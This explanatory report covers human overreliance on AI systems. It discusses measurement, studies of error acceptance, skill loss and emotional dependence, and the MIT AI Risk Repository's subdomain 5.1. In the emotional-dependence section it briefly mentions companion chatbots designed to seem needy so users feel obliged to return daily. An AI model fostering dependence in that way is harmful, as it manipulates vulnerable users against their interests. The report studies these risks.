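# Overreliance on AI Systems After Deployment: How Risk Taxonomies Classify It

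## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on an AI system means relying on it more than its performance warrants. In one familiar case, lawyers used a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, to help prepare a court brief, and the brief they filed cited six court cases that the model had made up. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites this as one of the signs that skilled professionals also accept output that merely sounds plausible, especially when they lack the time to check it.

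Researchers who study the dangers of AI classify cases like this one in risk taxonomies, which sort risks into named classes so that people can compare and count them. A hazard is something that can cause harm, here a system that invents court cases in fluent legal prose. Harm is the damage, such as a lost claim. Risk combines how likely that harm is with how severe it would be. The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system and puts it on the market. The deployer, such as a law firm that buys an AI research assistant for its staff, uses the system in its own work or offers it to its customers. The user is the person who types the question and reads the answer.

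### Misuse, disuse and trust

Psychologists and engineers studied overreliance long before chatbots, in cockpits, on ships and in control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that an operator voluntarily switches a machine on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, and false alarms are a common cause of it. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can lead to both misuse and disuse. Misuse in this sense doesn't imply bad intent, but later writing on AI often reserves the word for deliberate attempts to harm or defraud, which are better called malicious misuse.

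Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, added the user's state of mind and distinguished it from the user's conduct. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help with a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Lee and See link the two by drawing on Ajzen and Fishbein's account that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, for example, yet have no time to engage it. Conversely, someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) mentions that people may also follow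 a machine to avoid responsibility for the decision.

Trust is well calibrated, in Lee and See's terms, when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. One of their examples of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their examples of distrust include paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Trust has what they call functional specificity when a person trusts the functions of one system to different degrees. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, applies this idea to lawyers, who need to know task by task where a tool is strong and where it is weak. The lawyers with the six citations arguably missed this distinction, since a model's skill at drafting a paragraph is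 little evidence that its citations are reliable.

A questionnaire about trust is a poor measure of overreliance if people's trust in a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether they do. A person can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. Experimenters have to observe what people do with the output to find out whether they overrely on it.

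Automation bias is a user's psychological tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including their own judgment. Mosier and colleagues formally defined it, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes their description of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a machine's wrong instruction. It is one of several causes of overreliance, and a person in a hurry may behave the same way without it.

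### Four outcomes and a worked example

*Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, says overreliance occurs when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs, which experimenters can count. Underreliance is the opposite, rejecting or ignoring output that is right. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), researchers have studied underreliance less, although it can do as much harm. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a follow-up on systems that generate text and images, arranges the possibilities in a two-by-two table. The version below uses invented figures for a user who answers 100 questions with help from an AI system that is right on 80 of them.

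| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output is right | 76 (correct reliance on the AI) | 4 (underreliance) | 80 |
| AI output is wrong | 15 (overreliance) | 5 (correct self-reliance) | 20 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that the user rejects, here 4 of 80, or 5%. If the user corrects every wrong output they reject and replaces every right output they reject with a wrong answer, 81 of the 100 final answers are right, made up of 76 accepted outputs and 5 corrections.

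So a user who let through three quarters of the machine's mistakes ends with a respectable score, one better than the machine manages alone. This is possible because the two rates have different denominators. The 75% applies only to the 20 occasions on which the AI was wrong. If *a* is the share of questions the AI gets right, *o* the overreliance rate and *u* the underreliance rate, the share of right final answers is

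*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

which here gives 0.76 + 0.05 = 0.81. The better the AI, the smaller the second term, and the less the overreliance rate shows in the total.

The good total is limited reassurance, because it would have been 96 if the user had caught all 20 mistakes and still rejected the same four correct answers. The user raised the AI's score by only one, correcting five wrong answers but rejecting four right ones. If the AI were right on 95 questions and the user corrected wrong answers and rejected right ones at the same rates, the pair would average about 91.5 right answers, fewer than the AI's 95 alone.

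Benefit and overreliance also occur together in real experiments. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), participants used software that raises alerts about prescribing errors. The software reduced errors by 58.8% when it was correct and increased them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. Most of the errors that participants missed because the software gave no alert were serious. If both sets of cases were equally error-prone to begin with, the software prevents more errors than it causes once it is right about 60% of the time. A hospital could reasonably want such a system and still worry about its failures.

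An overall score can also improve when people get no better at catching the AI's mistakes, which is visible only if the results are split into the table's two rows. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

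### What the rate leaves out

The table classifies each decision by whether the AI turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance. They contrast it with a strategy-graded standard, under which relying on the AI is appropriate when one would expect it to do better than the person. Their example is a task on which the human is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. An unsure person who follows the AI acts sensibly, but the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong still counts as overreliance in the table. Someone who accepted everything from that system would have an overreliance rate of 100%.

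The phrase "more than its performance warrants" defines overreliance by the user's strategy, and acceptance of wrong output is a countable proxy for it. The proxy works well enough when people had some way to notice the mistake. But strategy grading can favor an approach that produces fewer right answers. In the earlier example of 100 questions, suppose the user would get 60 right unaided. Strategy grading would recommend accepting every AI answer, which yields 80 right answers, one fewer than the user gets by choosing, imperfectly, which ones to accept.

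Whether the user could have checked the output therefore matters a lot, but the rate doesn't account for it. Anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in a minute, whereas a patient has no way to verify the reading of a scan. Accepting a wrong output counts the same in both cases. The table also counts a right answer accepted blindly as a success. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) observes that most measures infer overreliance from final results in this way. Fewer studies examine how people interact with the output, for instance how thoroughly they read, edit or verify it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether people click on the sources. Someone who relies heavily on AI output and hardly ever checks it may be overrelying even while the answers happen to be right.

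The simple count also omits the user's initial answer. Raees and Papangelis add whether that answer was correct, which expands the four possible outcomes to eight. When the initial answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are all wrong, the simple count records overreliance, although the AI may not have changed anything. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases. They measure how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's correct one, and how often people who start with a correct answer keep it when the AI is wrong. Of the 22 studies in the review, ten used this approach and ten used the older, simple count.

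The measure also leaves out stakes, since a misjudged tweet and a wrong dose each add one to the same cell. Microsoft's guidance page *Overreliance on AI* rates the damage as greater in high-stakes tasks. Stakes affect how people behave, too, and Raees and Papangelis cite findings that people overrely less when a right answer is worth the effort, as with an email to one's boss, than when little depends on it. It is therefore doubtful how far laboratory rates apply in hospitals or courts, because 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

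The table is hard to fill in for LLMs because it requires each output to be wholly right or wholly wrong, and the user to accept or reject it at a single moment. A chatbot's answer can be partly right, the user may keep one paragraph and drop a claim from the next, and the model may influence the user over many turns of conversation. Researchers adapt the measure where they can. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, defined overreliance as failing to detect errors in flawed output, and underreliance as doubting or correcting output that had no errors. For advice about a marriage or a career, there is no established correct answer to measure reliance against.

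The table's count does not include effects that build up over months. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure in a single instance, from overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting the system for one's own judgment and learning. Overdependence includes loss of skill and emotional dependence. A person could accept only correct answers for a year, and so never overrely by the table's count, yet still forget how to do the work. *Offloading Score* (2026) reports an attempt to measure some of these effects by testing how much users understood after working with AI. Heavier reliance was weakly correlated with poorer understanding (−0.145, compared with −0.101 for the best competing measure). Some people relied heavily on AI and still understood the material well, apparently because they were using it to learn.

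The disciplines share fairly little common ground on overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues, drawing on psychology, computer science, management and neighbouring fields, report that definitions converge on three points: overreliance is typically unintentional, it emerges when the user's trust or expectations do not match the system, and it produces measurable failures in judgment or oversight. The first point fits the lawyers, who did not intend to cite invented cases. The second is what Lee and See call poor calibration, and it leaves out people who rely on a system merely to save time, a motive that Ibrahim and colleagues themselves list. The third holds where someone can say what the right answer was, but much less well in open conversation.

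Their own definition covers accepting incorrect outputs, but also inappropriately delegating decisions to an AI system, which the table cannot represent. Such delegation borders on unsafe use, which is using a system in a situation it is not fit for, such as a medical emergency. A person who asks a chatbot about crushing chest pain instead of calling an ambulance has already made the mistake before there is any answer to accept or reject.

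## Three kinds of overreliance and the evidence for each

People use "overreliance" to mean accepting wrong AI output, losing skills, or becoming emotionally dependent on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues group the last two under "overdependence." The three arise in different ways and require different kinds of evidence.

In this report, error acceptance means following wrong AI output. Skill loss means becoming less able or less willing to do a task without AI. Emotional dependence means needing an AI system for comfort or company to a degree that harms the user or their other relationships.

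### Accepting wrong output

Error acceptance can happen within a minute, when a person asks a chatbot a question and gets a fluent answer with a reason attached. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that the answer's fluency and confidence prevent the doubt that would normally start the person working through the problem, and the person adopts the answer as their own. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender and contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone deliberately hands one part of a job to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest. To measure cognitive surrender, an experimenter has to control when the AI is wrong and compare the results with those of people who had no AI.

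Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first study, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation.

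People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0% on average compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Chatbot users who received more puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong were not significantly less confident.

Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, a figure (79.8% before rounding) that covers only the puzzles on which participants chose to open the chat. They opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, so they consulted it and followed its mistake on about 42% of those puzzles.

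Many of them would have made the same mistake anyway. People working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are already tempted to give. The chatbot's wrong answers raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points, to 68.5%. That is still a large effect, but much smaller than a reader might infer from the 80% figure. The group with the chatbot did slightly better overall, with about 51% of answers right against 46%, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. At these rates, the chatbot would have needed to be right on only 36% of the puzzles for the group to do as well as people working alone. The overall result would be worse on tasks that people usually get right by themselves.

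It is also unclear how much thinking the participants gave up. Across the three studies, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave classed all of these cases as surrender. But the chatbot explained each answer, so these cases could include participants who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing as well as those who just copied the number. Following the chatbot was also not obviously foolish, since participants who had found ChatGPT reliable before had little reason to suspect that the experimenters had tampered with it.

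In their third study, 238 of the 450 people recruited online learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct one. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. The pay and the feedback changed together, so we can't tell which helped. Even with feedback, these participants still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second study, with 485 people, a 30-second time limit lowered scores generally but hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice (72.3% against 74.6%).

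In the first study, the odds that a person followed a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, and about three quarters lower for each additional standard deviation on a two-minute intelligence test.

The electronic prescribing experiment described earlier found the same pattern on a clinical task, which is closer to professional work than volunteers solving trick questions. Much of the evidence on LLMs at work consists of individual cases. Ibrahim and colleagues mention programmers who accept code with security vulnerabilities despite having the expertise to reject it. They also had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures, and found that overreliance accounted for a sustained share of the incidents over the past decade. Such reports show that error acceptance does damage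 outside the laboratory, but they can't show how often it happens, because people rarely report the mistakes that professionals catch.

### Losing skill and persistence

People lose skills gradually when they repeatedly hand tasks to an AI, because each time they miss the practice and are a little less prepared for the next task. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two ways this process could reinforce itself. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone starts to feel slow. And people who rarely struggle through a problem don't find out what they can manage, which makes them quicker to give up. Both effects would make it more tempting to hand over the next task. To show skill loss, a study has to compare how people perform once the AI is gone with how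 similar people who never had it perform, preferably after some time has passed.

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the experimenters had already given it each problem's solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their score. The second experiment repeated the design with better controls, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college admission test.

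| Experiment by Liu and colleagues | People analysed | Problems solved alone, after AI / without AI before | Problems skipped, after AI / without AI before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions, but participants with the AI could pass that filter by copying its answers. The filter removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more people who were weak at fractions stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to six points, about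 a fifth of a problem on a three-problem test, and the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. The evidence that people perform worse after using AI is therefore firmer than the evidence that they give up sooner.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%, and those who ignored the assistant solved 89%. But participants chose how to use it. Ignoring the assistant should not by itself have improved anyone's score, so the people who did so were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the three easy problems at the start showed no significant difference between the groups.

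The gap at the end of all three experiments may instead show that the control group learned something, not that the AI group lost anything. The control group practised on every problem and saw the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group practised very little. Liu and colleagues stress this lost practice, and cite work on medical training that calls the failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling". Failing to acquire a skill and losing one have much the same result for a student, but only loss is a danger for an experienced professional.

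The experiments also lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the results don't show whether the effect survives until the next day or builds up over a year. Their paper cites two other randomised studies from 2025 that covered more realistic learning. Bastani and colleagues found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version built to guide them partly reduced the harm. Barcaui found lasting declines among undergraduates who had done coursework with AI.

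Losing a skill isn't always bad. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that being slow at mental arithmetic matters little for people who use calculators, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about LLMs because LLMs are less reliable and people use them for reading, writing and judgment, skills people also need to notice when an LLM is wrong.

The best-known study of professionals concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes its design. Four Polish centres introduced software that detects growths during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before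 its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance was part of the cause. But the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists changes over time, the season and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. The last is a serious concern because doctors who have a new detection tool may not choose at random which patients to examine without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone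 was responsible. Even if it was, the doctors may not have forgotten anything. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that they could instead have changed where they focus or direct their gaze, which might be easier to reverse.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since failed to find the effect. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, the share went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After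 adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no real change between the less experienced doctors' first and last periods, and so no evidence that using the software had improved or weakened their own skills.

The two results conflict less than the headlines suggest. The Polish study estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. The Norwegian trial, using a different measure, estimated a 7% fall for experienced doctors, with a range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A drop in detection from 28% to somewhere between 23% and 26% would fit both. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and the experienced ones found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Some loss of skill after a few months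 of AI assistance is plausible but unproven.

### Emotional and social dependence

Emotional dependence develops from the qualities that make a chatbot good company. *AI in Psychotherapy* describes how constant availability makes the system seem reliable and personalised answers make the user feel known. The user turns to it when upset, finds comfort and so returns. Some products encourage this. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* mentions chatbots that unlock new abilities the more someone talks to them, and others programmed to seem needy so that the user feels obliged to check on them every day. Harm begins when the user can no longer cope with distress any other way, or neglects other people.

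The amount of use is a poor guide to dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people may use a system for the same number of hours, one for casual enjoyment and the other as a central way of managing their emotions. Good evidence would show that people suffer or lose control when they can't reach the system, and that their lives get worse because of it.

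Researchers can look for this by taking the AI away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 for one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. The control group gave up AI assistants for a day so that both groups would experience abstaining and be less likely to guess or act out what the researchers expected.

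Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.03). This difference is small, about enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. The group also reported more in-person contact and more social support, but no significant change in working time. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey.

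This seems to show a change in whom people turned to for help more than emotional dependence on ChatGPT. About 84% of participants used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. In 7.7% of their written answers, participants in the two-week group mentioned asking friends, family or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the AI. Zhao and colleagues call this displacement. It can happen without an emotional bond, for example when someone asks the chatbot how a spreadsheet works and so misses a conversation with a colleague.

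On average, participants' emotional state didn't change significantly when they gave up AI, which suggests they weren't emotionally dependent on it. But the study was poorly suited to detecting dependence, because it admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and those who most need a chatbot's company would presumably have refused. The results also rely mainly on self-reports, and participants knew how long they were abstaining.

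OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use more directly. They surveyed roughly 4,000 ChatGPT users, analysed conversations with its voice version and ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used different versions of the chatbot for 28 days, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a scoping review, describes a randomised study over several weeks in which heavy or emotionally expressive use sometimes went with greater emotional reliance and loneliness, while other patterns of use suggested short-term relief. If participants are randomly assigned a version of a chatbot but choose how much to talk to it, a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show which came first, because people who are already lonely may talk to it more.

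The same difficulty affects surveys that follow people over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), with 439 participants in its second wave, found that greater engagement with chatbots was associated with lower well-being through reduced in-person contact. This fits the displacement that Zhao and colleagues describe, and the pattern held when the researchers excluded people who had stopped using chatbots. But the pattern would also appear if people withdrew from others for an unrelated reason and filled the time with a chatbot.

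### The dispute over attachment and addiction

Many studies in this area go further and describe attachment or addiction, though whether those terms are justified is disputed. In psychology, attachment has a fairly strict definition that dates back to John Bowlby's work in 1969. An attached person seeks the other's presence, is distressed by separation, finds safety with them and uses them as a base from which to explore the world. *Human-AI attachment*, a review, reports that some scholars want chatbot research to keep to this definition, and that studies have found behaviour resembling attachment in this sense among users of Replika, a companion app.

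Questionnaires may measure something looser than attachment in Bowlby's sense. One scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in studies with 1,259 people, covers emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and treating the AI with respect or moral consideration. Comfort and closeness overlap with Bowlby's account, but being polite to a chatbot doesn't indicate attachment as he defined it.

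*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial that discusses this scale, proposes looking at whether a person can adapt to losing a particular AI companion. Someone who depends only on what a system can do should be content with an equally capable replacement, while someone with a bond to one companion may not be. The editorial suggests, as a hypothesis, the name "AI attachment dysregulation" for cases where the difficulty lasts and interferes with daily life. It also allows that a bond with an AI can support a person's life, a possibility that a label such as addiction largely excludes.

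Addiction researchers look for signs such as salience (an activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance and withdrawal. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review, found that many studies adapt such criteria from research on gaming, social media or the internet, although addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis. PsyPost describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments in which users reported salience and failed attempts to quit. These accounts should be taken seriously, but people who post about chatbot addiction are almost certainly not typical users, and critics of the label object that there is little evidence of impaired daily functioning.

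The studies are also weak evidence overall. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* examined 36 studies of AI dependence, of which 19 were correlational. In the one experiment it describes, the manipulation had no significant effect, though people who used chatbots voluntarily were at higher risk of problematic use. The review also cites a finding that over 76% of regular users showed mild to moderate problematic use. That share is so high that the questionnaire probably counts some ordinary habitual use as problematic.

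*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) graded 22 empirical records on chatbot use and dependence, rating 16 as lower-leverage evidence and six as moderate. Yan worked alone and doesn't claim that others could reproduce the selection of records, so the exact numbers matter less than the agreement between the two reviews.

Some users seem to become dependent on chatbots in ways that hurt them. It is still unclear how many do, or how often the chatbot is the cause. For now, "emotional dependence" is a better term than "addiction" because it describes the harm without implying a diagnosis.

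### Where the three come apart

The experiments separate the three problems fairly well, although none of the researchers intended this. Shaw and Nave's participants copied a chatbot's mistakes within a single session, which is hardly enough time to lose a skill or form a bond. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the assistant had the correct solutions to the fraction problems. Participants had almost no wrong answers to accept, so their overreliance rate would have a denominator close to zero, yet they did worse afterwards. Participants in the deactivation experiment became less lonely without AI, although few of them had used it mainly for company.

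It is harder to find research on people who check every answer and are still emotionally dependent, but such a person is easy to imagine. Someone might verify each medical claim a chatbot makes and still be unable to get through a bad evening without it. Another person could spend all week pasting the chatbot's mistakes into a report without noticing them or feeling attached to it.

Ibrahim and colleagues say that overreliance and overdependence can each arise alone, but may also occur together and reinforce each other. They also suggest that emotional attachment could make people rely on a model more for factual tasks, though they leave that question to future research. The deactivation experiment may show another link. Two weeks after it ended, people who had given up AI for longer reported feeling more competent and autonomous than the control group. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't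 find this difference when the experiment ended, and feeling more competent doesn't show that people were more competent.

A taxonomy that puts all three problems in one category can therefore mislead its users, even if it is right that the problems are related. Defining overreliance as relying on a system more than its performance warrants fits error acceptance well but skill loss badly. A reliable assistant's performance may fully warrant each request a student makes for an answer, and the harm appears only over many requests. For emotional dependence, it is unclear what "performance" would mean.

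The three kinds of overreliance may also change in different directions as AI improves. A more accurate system gives people fewer errors to accept, but it may make skill loss worse, since people have less reason to do the work themselves, and it needn't reduce emotional dependence at all. If a combined count of all three stayed level for five years, it could mean that nothing had changed, or that fewer people were accepting errors while more were losing skills. Warning people that the system makes mistakes is aimed only at the acceptance of errors.

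The sources of evidence also differ. Ibrahim and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases where people had relied on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. Such a search can find an invented citation, because there is a date, a document and someone to complain. It will usually miss a doctor whose detection rate falls by a few points over several months, or a person who gradually stops calling friends. A category based on incident reports will therefore consist mostly of error acceptance, even if its label is broader.

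Researchers add to the confusion by using "overreliance" for different things. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and well-being, describes a survey of people with experience of AI friendship apps in which "overreliance" was associated with loneliness and fear of social judgment. If a taxonomy listed this survey beside Shaw and Nave's experiments under the same name, the two would appear to measure the same thing. A taxonomy can avoid this and still keep one broad heading if it records, for each risk, whether the person accepted an error, lost an ability or came to need the system's company.

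## Where the MIT AI Risk Repository places overreliance and unsafe use

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks that researchers collected from existing lists and sorted under common headings. Overreliance falls under subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", one of two subdomains in the domain of human-computer interaction. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) first listed 777 risks from 43 documents. The updated version, published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026, lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

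The MIT AI Risk Repository was built because existing lists of AI risks were hard to compare. Two lists could each have a "privacy" entry that covered different risks, and companies and regulators had no common list to check for risks they had overlooked.

### Building the repository

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven collections of preprints. They looked for documents that combined terms for AI with words such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and words such as "risk" or "harm". Two of them screened the results with software that learns from the screeners' choices and shows the likely candidates first. They then checked the works that the documents they had found cited, and the works that cited those documents. They also asked the people who wrote the documents, and other experts, what the search had missed.

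The repository's team included only documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. They left out works about one industry, one place or one kind of risk, and anything not in English. Passi and Vorvoreanu's review of overreliance would therefore not qualify, nor would a study of endoscopists who use detection software. The repository records how general lists of AI risks describe overreliance, which can differ a good deal from what researchers who study overreliance have found.

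Five members of the team copied the risks into a spreadsheet with page numbers, keeping the original authors' presentation. The team sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers choose an existing classification that seems to suit their purpose and try to code every item with it. They look for themes among the items that don't fit, add or change categories, and code again until the classification covers all the relevant items.

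To classify harms, the team started from a taxonomy of language-model risks that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022, which already had a category for human-computer interaction. The risks that most often did not fit it concerned the safety and limitations of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and competition or poor governance in AI development. The team expanded it to cover these, producing the Domain Taxonomy, which sorts risks by kind of hazard or harm into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. To classify causes, the team started from a 2016 taxonomy by Yampolskiy and developed the Causal Taxonomy, which sorts each risk by entity, intent and timing. The team kept the two taxonomies separate because some of the lists it had collected explained how risks arise and others named the resulting harms, and neither kind of category would fit inside the other.

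Starting from someone else's classification is quick, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it also imposes a particular "lens". For example, overreliance sits under human-computer interaction partly because Weidinger and colleagues had such a heading, and it worked well enough that the coders had no reason to remove it. If the team had started from a list organised by the victim's injury, they might have put emotional dependence with mental health and invented court citations with misinformation.

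### What subdomain 5.1 covers

The repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes domain 5 as risks from "problematic relationships between humans and AI systems". The three-sentence definition of 5.1 covers rather different problems.

The subdomain's short description begins with users who anthropomorphise, trust or rely on AI systems. Anthropomorphising a chatbot means treating it as if it had human feelings or intentions. In a longer description, Slattery and colleagues explain that a system that uses convincing natural language can seem human-like, which leads people to have too much confidence in what it can do. People who also come to trust it emotionally are more likely to follow its suggestions and disclose personal information.

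Read literally, this opening is too broad, because relying on an AI system isn't a risk in itself and the short definition doesn't require the reliance to be excessive. The longer description is limited to people who trust or rely on systems "beyond their actual capabilities", which is close to what Lee and See call overtrust. But many people who use the taxonomy will read only the short definition.

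The next clause covers "emotional or material" dependence on AI systems, and inappropriate relationships with them or expectations of them. Neither description explains material dependence, but it presumably means needing a system for practical purposes, such as earning a living.

Other people can also exploit a user's trust, for example by using the user's attachment to a chatbot to collect personal information or manipulate the user. The user's overreliance makes the harm possible, but someone else intends it. Such cases overlap with the subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which is 4.3 in the *Patterns* version and 4.2 on the website.

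"Unsafe use" in the title means using AI in critical situations for which it isn't suitable. The definition's example is a medical emergency. The longer description gives the example of a person in a mental health crisis who has formed a connection with an AI system and asks it for psychotherapy. If the system gives insensitive or destructive advice, the person could be in immediate danger.

Finally, overreliance can "compromise autonomy and weaken social ties". Slattery and colleagues describe people who find AI systems such satisfying company that they withdraw from human relationships. If many people did this, social ties would weaken. Those who withdrew could also suffer, because people often need relationships in which the other party genuinely cares about them in return. This change would take years and involve many people, unlike a medical emergency, which may be over in an hour.

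Subdomain 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people who delegate key decisions to AI systems, and AI systems whose decisions reduce people's control over their lives. People may feel disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life or, in the definition's phrase, "cognitively enfeebled". The longer description includes people who become worse at thinking critically and solving problems because AI does some of their creative and analytical work for them. It also includes organisations that hand over control to AI to cut costs or keep up with competitors, which may leave people subject to opaque decisions that they can hardly challenge.

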